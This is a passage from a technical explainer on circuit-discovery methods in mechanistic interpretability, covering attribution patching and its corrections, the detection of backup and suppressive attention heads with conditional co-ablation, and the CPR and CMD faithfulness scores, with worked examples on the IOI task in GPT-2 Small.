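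Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a component by multiplying the change in the component's output by the gradient of the score in the clean run. This first-order estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the clean and patched outputs. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once. AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) recommends using them as a filter, then exactly patching the components with the largest estimates.

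This form of attribution patching approximates noising, so compensation affects it too. In the made-up model, raising A's output by 1 lowers N's output by 1/3 and B's by 1/2, so the gradient is 1 − 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The estimated effect of reducing A from 3 to 0 is therefore −3 × 1/6 = −0.5. This matches the noising result exactly but is much smaller in magnitude than the 3 that A writes.

The estimate can also be a poor approximation of noising itself when there is saturation, meaning that the gradient is close to zero in the clean run but large elsewhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a function that changes by 0.993 in total but has a gradient of only 0.034 at the endpoint. Attention often saturates. Suppose a token's attention score is 6 above its only competitor's, so it gets 99.75% of the attention, and a patch moves the score to 6 below. The token loses almost all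 its attention, but the gradient predicts a loss of only about 3 percentage points.

Cancellation is a separate problem, and it matters most for components whose removal the model compensates for. Head A has a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of −2.5 through N and B, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a fifth, giving −3, the estimated total is zero and the head disappears from the ranking.

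### AtP\* and GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, has a fix for each problem. The attention fix applies to queries and keys, the vectors that a head compares to set its attention:

1. Run both prompts and store every query, key and attention share.
2. For each query, recompute the attention shares using its corrupted value and the clean keys. For each key, recompute them with only that key corrupted.
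3. Multiply the actual change in attention by the gradient with respect to the attention shares.

The fix computes the softmax exactly and applies the straight-line assumption only to what follows it. An efficient implementation adds less compute than two forward passes.

GradDrop deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output. This gives $L$ estimates for each component, which it combines as

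$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat I_\ell(n)\right|$$

where $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. Return to the case where the gradient overestimates the indirect effect, and suppose A, N and B are in separate layers. N now appears to subtract 1.2 and B 1.8. Blocking N's layer gives A an effect of 1.2, blocking B's gives 1.8, and blocking A's own layer gives 0. In a three-layer model the result is 3/2 = 1.5 instead of zero. In a 36-layer model where the other layers play no part, it is 3/35, or about 0.09, so a repaired component may still rank low.

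In Pythia-12B, GradDrop raised the estimated ranks of several important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. Two of the worst misses had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation would produce. A third had no direct effect, so its cancellation must have been of a different kind.

GradDrop discards the sign of each estimate, so it can't separate suppressive components from helpful ones. Its scores are also better for ranking components than for measuring their effects. Kramár and colleagues tested only whether AtP\* found the components with large noising effects. They note that noising itself may underrate a component when later parts compensate, and that GradDrop should reduce this problem somewhat because it sometimes blocks the layer that compensates.

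They recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, cancellation tends to average out, so the attention fix alone is enough for attention heads, and plain attribution patching is enough for neurons. They then patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and use the results to put an upper limit on the size of any effect they missed.

### Correcting the straight-line assumption

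The attention fix corrects only the first nonlinear step after a query or key. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from further downstream. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

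$$\hat I_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla Y\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the component's output and $H$ is the curvature of the whole later computation. The new term takes one extra backward pass per component. If it is large compared with the first term, the original estimate is unreliable, so it also shows which components need correcting.

In GPT-2 Small, previous-token head L4H11 ranked 7th on IOI by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head to 12th. It also reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18.1% to 12.0% of the range of true effects. When Zhang and Wang split the change into five steps, that error fell to 3.0%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, however, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to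 47.5%. Using five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

Exact measurements can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched 256 neurons per layer in Gemma-2-9B, made up of a representative sample and the neurons with the largest estimates. They shifted the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the median error in the sample. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

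Another correction uses each head's typical error, learned from earlier prompts. It cut the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. All these corrections are meant to bring the estimates closer to the result of patching one component alone. If another component compensates for that patch, even a perfect correction will reproduce the distortion.

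### Redundancy inside attention

Compensation can also occur within a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that gives three positions attention shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing the first position's attention score moves its share to the second, so the output is still 1, and the same happens in reverse when the second is removed. Removing both scores lowers the output to 0.

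This is an OR circuit, and the gradient misses it too. If $s_j$ is the attention share of position $j$ and $g_j$ is the effect of that share on the model's output, the gradient for the attention score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When all the positions with sizeable shares of attention carry the same information, their $g$ values are equal and the gradient is close to zero. The queries and keys that produced the attention scores then look unimportant, as do the earlier components that supplied them. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

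Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), runs the model normally and changes only the backward pass:

1. **Attention.** It recomputes the softmax with a temperature of 2, which evens out the shares. If the shares are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the third rises to about 0.07. The contrast with that position then counts for more, and the gradient for the first two becomes several times larger.
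2. **Normalisation.** It holds the divisor fixed, so the gradient leaves out the self-repair that normalisation causes.
3. **Products.** It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts 360 because it counts the input's full effect once through the query and again through the key.

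Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark that builds circuits from the highest-scoring connections and measures how much of the model's performance they keep. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching and 1.56 for the next-best method tested on every task. On a second measure, which scores how closely the circuits match the full model, GIM and that next-best method did about equally well.

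When Zhang and Wang tested how well GIM predicts the effect of patching one head, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This doesn't conflict with the result above, because GIM estimates what would happen if several interacting attention scores changed together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes the scores always change together, which won't be true of every change.

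### Components that matter only together

Redundant components can look dispensable when ablated one at a time and still be essential as a group. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, to sort lists of numbers, then looked for components that had large gradients but whose ablation did little damage. Ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating all of them in a model at once lowered it by 43.8 points.

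Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component, not with the sum for the group. Ye's threshold picked out 35 such heads across the ten models, or 3.5 per model. Their separate effects add up to a loss of about 11 points, so the joint loss was closer to four times the predicted loss.

Results also varied widely between models. In one, the average single loss was −0.5 points, a slight improvement, but the joint loss was 73 points. In another, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14, so adding two single losses would give 18 points and overestimate the joint damage.

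The study is sometimes relevant to pruning, where people delete parts with small gradients, but it doesn't test attribution patching. Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to each component's weights, which reflects how sensitive the model is to changes in those weights. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient with respect to a component's output by a particular change in that output. The joint ablations are still good evidence that single ablations can badly underestimate a group's importance.

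### Choosing a score

The right score depends on what the analyst wants to know:

| Question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| How much does the component itself write towards the answer? | Direct effect |
| What would the model lose if only this component failed? | Noising |
| Can the component move the answer without the rest of the clean computation? | Denoising |
| Does its effect depend on the state of the rest of the model? | Interaction effect |
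| Do two components share a job or depend on each other? | Cross-interaction |
| Which of a very large number of components deserve an exact test? | Attribution patching or AtP\*, then exact patching |
| How important are several attention links that carry the same information? | Joint ablation, or GIM as an estimate |

If a model is small enough to patch exactly, it makes sense to run both noising and denoising and keep any component that ranks high on either. On IOI, this would retain all the name movers and the heads that detect repetition. The ranking should use the absolute value of each score, with the sign recorded separately, so that the negative heads stay in the list.

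This procedure can still miss a backup head. L11H9 scores only 0.030 by denoising and 0.045 by noising, and its interaction effect is close to zero. Ablating the name movers more than doubles its importance, but the analyst has to know beforehand which heads to ablate.

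## Finding backup components that look idle

Researchers could measure how L11H9 responds to losing the name movers because earlier work had labelled it a backup. Most models have no such labels, so the analyst has to search for backups. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation (CoAx) for this search. It measures how much each head matters before and after removing a chosen set of other heads.

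### Why scores from the intact model can fail

The case for removing something first rests on a small proof. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. Heads $b$ and $n$ both have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The model's logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w$$

where $w$ is a change in the logits that favours the right answer. Head $n$ doesn't appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant.

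While the main heads are present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $b$, so ablating $b$ changes nothing and its gradient is zero. The same is true of $n$. Any score based only on a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore give the two heads the same value. Once the main heads are removed, the bracket equals $b$, so ablating $b$ removes $w$ entirely, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing.

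A backup component doesn't affect the output while other components are doing its job, so it looks the same as a component with no job. A cleverer formula can't distinguish them, because the measurements it uses are identical in both cases.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects backup heads to what philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces an effect before another can. Changing one cause at a time tends to miss the second cause, and the paper argues that this problem affects any method that intervenes on one part of a network at a time.

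The proof shows only that such a pair of heads can exist. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating parts already respond in the intact model, so real backups may never be fully idle. The proof also covers only measurements of one head at a time. Comparing how two heads behave together, or reading the weights that connect them, might still distinguish $b$ from $n$.

### How conditional co-ablation works

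The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, ablate every other head $u$ separately and record the change in the logits, $\delta z_u$.
3. Remove all of $S$ and record the damaged model's logits.
4. With $S$ still removed, ablate each head $u$ again and record the further change, $\delta z_{u|S}$.
5. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew:

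$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ turns a change in about 50,000 logits into one number:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_t p_0(t)\,(v_t - \bar v)^2$$

Here $v_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit, $p_0(t)$ is the token's probability in the intact model, and $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The measure is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. Raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged and scores zero. Changing one token's logit by 1 scores 0.25 if the token had a probability of 50%, but only about 0.01 if it had 1%. Computing the measure doesn't require the right answer, so CoAx works on unlabelled prompts.

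If A is the primary set in the made-up model with heads A, N and B, the ranking places the backup B above the suppressor N. With only two possible answers, $\mathcal{E}$ is proportional to the squared change in the logit difference. Ablating B changes the logit difference by 0 in the intact model and by 1.5 without A, so B scores 2.25 in squared units. Ablating N changes it by 1 in the intact model and by 0 without A, so N scores −1.

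CoAx therefore ranks N last, although N also contributed to the repair by no longer subtracting. The top of the list shows heads that take over, so an analyst would have to look elsewhere for suppressors that stop suppressing, as L10H7 does. Strongly negative scores could be a starting point, but a head that worked only by supplying input to the primary set would also get one.

### The cost of the search

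The change in a head's effect, $\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u$, is the cross-interaction between that head and the primary set treated as one unit. Gong and colleagues show that it includes every interaction between the head and any part of the set. If the set has just two heads, $s$ and $t$, the change is

$$I(u,s) + I(u,t) + I(u,s,t)$$

where $I$ is the part of a group's joint effect that its smaller subgroups don't explain. With three primary heads there are seven such terms for each candidate. CoAx measures their sum without working out each one, so terms with opposite signs can cancel.

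GPT-2 Small has 141 heads besides the name movers. Scoring them all takes 283 evaluations of the prompt set, plus the ordinary run. Testing each head with one name mover at a time would take 567 evaluations and would still miss interactions among three or more heads.

Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impossible. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads, but for all 144 heads the number of combinations has 44 digits. In the ten-head search, L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 had almost no effect when ablated alone but mattered in pairs. L9H9 and L10H0 are name movers.

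CoAx requires comparatively little compute. With 48 prompts on one GPU, it took about six seconds for GPT-2 Small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Recovering the IOI backups

Removing the three name movers lowers GPT-2 Small's margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight labelled backups as well lowers it by a total of 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects (0.67).

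Gong and colleagues used the name movers as the primary set and checked whether the eight backups ranked above the other 133 heads. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
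| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Attribution patching | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | Difference between the two states | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Difference between the two states | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. GradDrop does almost as well as CoAx once it uses the same comparison, and CoAx still scores 0.905 with a plain sum of squared logit changes in place of $\mathcal{E}$.

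A score of 0.941 still means that, on average, about eight of the 133 other heads rank above a given backup. CoAx's top eight heads include only four of the labelled backups, and its top twenty include six.

The labels are also biased towards this kind of method, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after removing the same three name movers. Ranking heads by how much their direct effect changes gives an even higher score, 0.971. A perfect score would not be ideal either, since removing the name movers barely affects some of the labelled backups.

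To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues built a second set of labels without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy what they attend to. The three with the largest direct effects were exactly the known name movers, and five with small direct effects formed the new "dormant" set. CoAx scored 0.983 on these labels, while single ablation scored 0.444. Three of the five are labelled backups, and the other two are L11H1 and L11H6.

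Several controls make it unlikely that CoAx simply responds to damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall effect on the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, recovery fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

Depth doesn't explain the result either. All eight backup heads are in the last three layers, but CoAx still scored 0.909 when the comparison included only heads from those layers.

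Holding the normalisation statistics at their intact values raised recovery from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept most of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to a negative value. Normalisation had been adding noise to the ranking, so it makes sense to freeze the statistics when the software supports it.

### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

A head could become more important after other heads are removed without compensating for their loss. To test for compensation, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while freezing CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by 0.90 more than when the name movers alone were removed. Freezing the labelled backups instead lowered it by a further 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by a further 0.27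 on average, with wide variation.

This is good evidence that the selected heads take part in the repair, but it doesn't show that they are backups. Freezing GradDrop's top eight heads lowered the margin by 1.36, though none of them is a labelled backup. A frozen suppressor keeps suppressing at full strength, which also lowers the margin, so the test can't distinguish the two kinds of repair.

The next test was whether the selected heads fill a gap in the circuit. If a circuit is complete, it should respond to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. Let $r$ be the drop in the margin when the name movers are removed. The incompleteness of circuit $C$ is then

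$$D(C) = |\,r(\text{full model}) - r(C)\,|$$

where $r(C)$ comes from running the model with only the circuit's heads active. A circuit without backups scored 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight lowered this to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the published circuit and 0.50 after adding random heads. But heads chosen only for their large effects in the damaged model did better still, at 0.18, and just one of those eight is a labelled backup. A low value of $D$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the circuit contains the right heads.

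The last comparison removed the name movers together with either CoAx's eight heads or the eight labelled backups. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 on average, which Gong and colleagues call a close match. That seems generous, because the difference was 1.24 with random heads in place of CoAx's, and the labelled knockout itself lowers the margin by only 1.30. The match was better for the full distribution over next tokens, where the KL divergence was 0.17 for CoAx and 0.47 for random heads.

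### Other mechanisms and models

Only the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small has documented backups, so tests elsewhere need another target. Gong and colleagues removed four different groups of heads, with three prompt templates for each. They froze the remaining heads one at a time and used the extra loss as a measure of the repair each head carried. CoAx's ranking agreed with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the agreement was weak:

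| Primary set | Average rank correlation with measured repair |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.030 |
| Average | 0.123 |

The 95% confidence interval for the average correlation runs from 0.047 to 0.201. The relationship is probably real, but it is too weak to reliably predict how much any particular head contributes to repair.

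They also tried eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more chosen by CoAx, and measured the model's performance on repeated random tokens. In all eight models, removing the heads CoAx chose did more damage than removing random ones, from 1.9 to 22 times as much.

Simpler methods often did as well. Averaged over model families, the factor was 6.70 for CoAx and 6.86 for GradDrop on the intact model, and single ablation beat CoAx in three of the eight models. A method can also score well on this test by finding any important heads, whether or not they were idle before. The test shows that CoAx can find useful heads in larger models, but gives little reason to prefer it to simpler methods there.

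### AND, OR and ADDER gates

An analyst can also look for redundancy without choosing a primary set. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections between components into three kinds of gate. AND and OR gates work as in the two-head circuits of the previous section, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. Their test model has two heads feeding one later component:

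| Gate | Output with both heads | With one head | With neither | Heads found by noising | Heads found by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both | Neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither | Both |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Both | Both |

The last two columns apply when each head is tested separately. A noising search that removes connections one after another can find one head of an OR gate. Removing the first head does no harm but makes the second essential, so the search keeps whichever head it tests last.

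The method builds one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compares them. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising count as OR, and those found by both count as ADDER. The two circuits need to be about the same size, because if one is much larger, some of its extra ADDER connections will look like AND or OR.

On IOI, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head feeding an induction head.

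Removing a circuit built with both methods damaged the model more than removing one of the same size built with noising alone, so the combined circuit had missed fewer alternative routes. The combined circuit was not clearly better at reproducing the model's output by itself. Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

The formula in the proof, $q + (1-q)b$, is an OR gate. Head $b$ is active, but it looks idle because its output makes no difference while the main heads are present. If both $q$ and $b$ are 0 on a corrupted prompt, restoring $b$ adds $w$, so denoising detects the head.

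Head B in the made-up model is idle in a different way. It writes nothing on the clean prompt because A is present, and nothing on the corrupted prompt because it has no name to copy. Swapping its output between the two runs therefore changes nothing, and the gate method would miss it. CoAx finds B by removing A, which lets B respond. The methods are complementary because the gate method can survey a whole circuit for redundancy, while CoAx can find heads that stay inactive until another component is removed.

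### Screening for heads that are active together

Heads that do the same job may also be active on the same inputs, which can be checked without ablating anything. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) records whether the largest share of attention each head gives to any one token is above or below that head's median. Xu then uses a statistical model to estimate which heads tend to be above or below together, controlling for the other heads, and a clustering algorithm to group them. Xu picks a promising group, partly using known head types, and tests whether ablating it does more harm than ablating five random groups of the same size.

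The groups passed this test in two models with about a billion parameters, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. On ordinary text, ablating ten heads in OLMo raised the loss by 1.44, while ablating random heads slightly lowered it. The groups failed the test in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Ablating a group of 22 heads in OLMoE lowered the loss by 0.65 on the kind of text where Xu found the group, and by 1.25 on other text. So when heads are active together, that is a reason to test them as a group, but it is not evidence that they help the model.

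In Pythia 1B, ablating nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later parts of the model rebuilt some of the lost output. The ablation may instead have lowered many logits together, which would reduce the correct token's logit without affecting the loss much. Measuring the correct token's margin over other tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

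Gong and colleagues tried a simpler version of Xu's idea on IOI to find backups, which Xu wasn't looking for. They ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers across prompts. They didn't remove any heads, and the ranking scored 0.93, almost the same as CoAx. This doesn't contradict their proof, because a ranking that compares heads with one another isn't a single-component score.

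However, much of this success came from the ranking's preference for late layers, where all the backups are. Among heads from the last three layers alone, its score fell to 0.776. The ranking is still useful for choosing candidates for CoAx to test, because it takes little compute.

### Choosing the primary set

The main weakness of CoAx is that the analyst must already know the primary set. Gong and colleagues knew the name movers from years of earlier work on one circuit, and they treat finding such a set in a new model as a separate problem.

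The set doesn't have to be complete. Using only one of the three name movers gave a recovery score of 0.94, and using two gave 0.97. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out name movers. Adding one unrelated head to the full set lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A short list of heads the analyst is sure about is therefore better than a long list that might contain mistakes.

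Using single ablation or noising to choose which heads to remove is risky, because compensation can hide primary heads such as L9H6 as well as their backups. Direct effects or denoising would be a safer starting point. A new circuit may have no labels to reveal a bad choice, and CoAx will return a ranked list whichever heads the analyst removes.

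## Building and scoring circuits that contain opposing parts

To turn a ranked list of heads into an explanation, the analyst has to decide which heads belong in the circuit, then test whether the circuit behaves like the model. Suppressive heads complicate both steps because a circuit often does better at the task without them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for their IOI circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when each head outside circuit $C$ outputs its average over three-name sentences. $F(M)$ is the same average for the full model $M$, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in a set $K$.

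- **Faithfulness:** the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- **Completeness:** for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. The circuit and the model should still agree after losing the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Each head should matter in at least one situation.

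The IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's margin of 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test by changing the margin by at least 1% of its original value. L10H7, for example, passed because removing it made a large difference once L11H10 had been removed.

Completeness is the hardest test because a 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. They also built sets one head at a time, each time adding the head that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost the whole margin, so the circuit is missing something important. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret most of them.

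### When a circuit beats the model

The made-up model with heads A, N and B shows why completeness matters. A writes 3, N subtracts a third of A's output, and B writes 1.5 minus half of A's output. The full model's margin is 2, or 1.5 without A. The table shows four possible circuits, with every head outside the circuit set to its output on the corrupted prompt, which is 0:

| Circuit | Margin | Share of the model's margin | Margin after removing A |
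|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 150% | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 150% | 1.5 |
| A and N | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| A, N and B | 2 | 100% | 1.5 |

The first circuit has the highest margin for its size, but it explains the model poorly. It predicts a margin of 3 when the model's is 2, and that removing A will lower the margin by 3 when it actually lowers it by only 0.5. Adding N corrects the first error, and adding B corrects the second. Only the circuit with all three heads matches the model both before and after A is removed.

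The same thing happens in GPT-2 Small. Removing both negative heads from the full IOI circuit raises its margin from 3.10 to 4.07, which is 114% of the model's. The faithfulness gap hardly changes in size, going from 0.46 below the model to 0.51 above it, so someone who looked only at its size might think the negative heads made no difference.

Leaving out suppressors can make a circuit look more faithful if it also leaves out helpers. Wang and colleagues tested a "naïve" circuit with no negative or backup heads and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Its gap from the model was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads from both the naïve circuit and the model, the model kept a much larger margin. The small gap probably came from errors that cancelled. However, the greedy search, which was the hardest completeness test, found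 gaps of similar size for the naïve and full circuits.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model learns labels from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin. The final circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, even though the added heads included some "brakes". The paper attributes this to the late heads outside the circuit, which act as brakes on balance, so removing them helps. By the standard of completeness, those heads still need explaining.

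### The benchmark's two scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want to find the parts that help a model do a task, while others want to find every part with a strong effect, including those that make the model worse. The benchmark scores each aim separately.

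Both scores start from the same ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, 1 means it matches the model, and anything above 1 is overshoot. The match gets worse as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction, whereas a larger value of the gap that Wang and colleagues used always means a worse match.

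A circuit's score also depends on how many parts the analyst keeps. Mueller and colleagues therefore build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and average over size:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If the ratio were 2 at every size, CPR would be 2 and CMD would be 1, so overshoot improves CPR and worsens CMD.

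The two scores also call for different rankings. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues add the connections with the highest signed scores first, which leaves suppressors until last. For CMD, they add those with the largest absolute scores first, which brings strong suppressors in early. The made-up model shows the effect. Ranked by signed direct effect, the order is A, B, N, and the ratios for circuits of one, two and three heads are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Ranked by absolute direct effect, the order is A, N, B, and the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 1. With a simple average over the three sizes in place of the integral, the scores are:

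| Ranking | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Absolute | 1.17 | 0.17 |

On real models, the difference can be much larger. These are some of the benchmark's results for IOI:

| Method | Model | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | GPT-2 Small | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | GPT-2 Small | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| Learned mask | GPT-2 Small | 0.97 | 0.03 |
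| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | GPT-2 Small | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Gemma-2-2B | 3.20 | 0.04 |

Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The learned mask comes from training a set of switches to reproduce the full model's predictions. It matches the model closely, so its CPR is near 1, less than half that of exact patching. A CPR of 3.20 means the circuits' average margin was more than three times the model's, which is possible only if they leave out a lot of opposition.

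Edin and colleagues object to CMD because a method that correctly identifies strong suppressors adds them to the circuit early, which can push the ratio well below 1. The criticism is fair for small circuits, where a suppressor may be added before the helpers it normally opposes. CPR is not a substitute, though, because it gives a method no credit for including suppressors. Plotting the ratio at each circuit size shows whether a poor CMD comes from ratios above 1 or below it.

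Neither score tests completeness. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this and say that measuring how badly the model does without the circuit isn't a reliable alternative, because removing only part of a circuit can ruin performance.

### Results from 2026

Overshoot has already affected comparisons between methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method that beat the runner-up by 46% to 343%, depending on the model and benchmark. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared this method with its own and found that most of its CPR lead on the benchmark came from overshoot. On a separate set of tasks, Matryoshka attribution had the best CPR for faithfulness but the worst CMD. The method may be very good at finding helpful parts, but its CPR lead is weak evidence that its circuits explain the model better.

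Capping the ratio at 1 would remove the credit for overshoot, but it wouldn't penalise a circuit for leaving out suppressors, so it can't replace CMD.

Improvement on both CPR and CMD is more convincing than improvement on only one. Zhang and Wang tested their curvature correction on six combinations of model and task. In five of them, the version that splits the change into several steps had a higher CPR and a lower CMD than both ordinary attribution patching and integrated gradients. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B.

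### Removing the circuit can hurt more than removing everything

An obvious way to check a circuit is to remove it and see how much of the model's performance disappears. We might expect removing every head to set the upper limit on the damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found otherwise in GPT-2 Small. They replaced heads' outputs at all positions with their outputs on a matching three-name prompt, and measured the change in the IOI margin over 1,000 pairs:

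| | 118 other heads intact | 118 other heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **26 circuit heads intact** | 0 | −1.44 |
| **26 circuit heads ablated** | −4.75 | −3.68 |

Ablating all 144 heads lowers the score by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 circuit heads lowers it by 4.75. This pattern held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it isn't due to a few unusual sentences.

Reading across the rows explains the result. With the circuit intact, ablating the other heads lowers the margin by 1.44, so those heads help. With the circuit already ablated, ablating them raises the margin by about 1.08, so they now hurt. Their contribution has moved by 1.44 + 1.08 = 2.52, which is the size of the interaction between the two groups. The joint cost is therefore

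$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 = 3.67$$

which matches the measured 3.68 apart from rounding.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so ablating all of them leaves the last position with no information about Mary or John. The margin should then be close to zero on average, so 3.68 is roughly the whole original margin. Ablating only the circuit takes the margin about 1 logit below zero, so the wrong name now has the higher logit. One plausible reason is that the other heads still read the original prompt, where John appears twice, and no S-inhibition heads remain to turn attention away from him. Vaidyanathan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

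The result affects a common test of whether a circuit is necessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, keeps only the parts outside the circuit, and accuracy should be close to zero if the circuit is necessary. On IOI, accuracy could be low partly because the other heads push towards the wrong name. Dividing the circuit's 4.75 by the model's 3.68 also gives 129%, which makes no sense as a share of the model's performance.

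Adding up single ablations doesn't solve the problem, because the separate effects of the 26 circuit heads sum to 5.66 logits, almost one logit more than their joint effect.

### How the ablation changes the score

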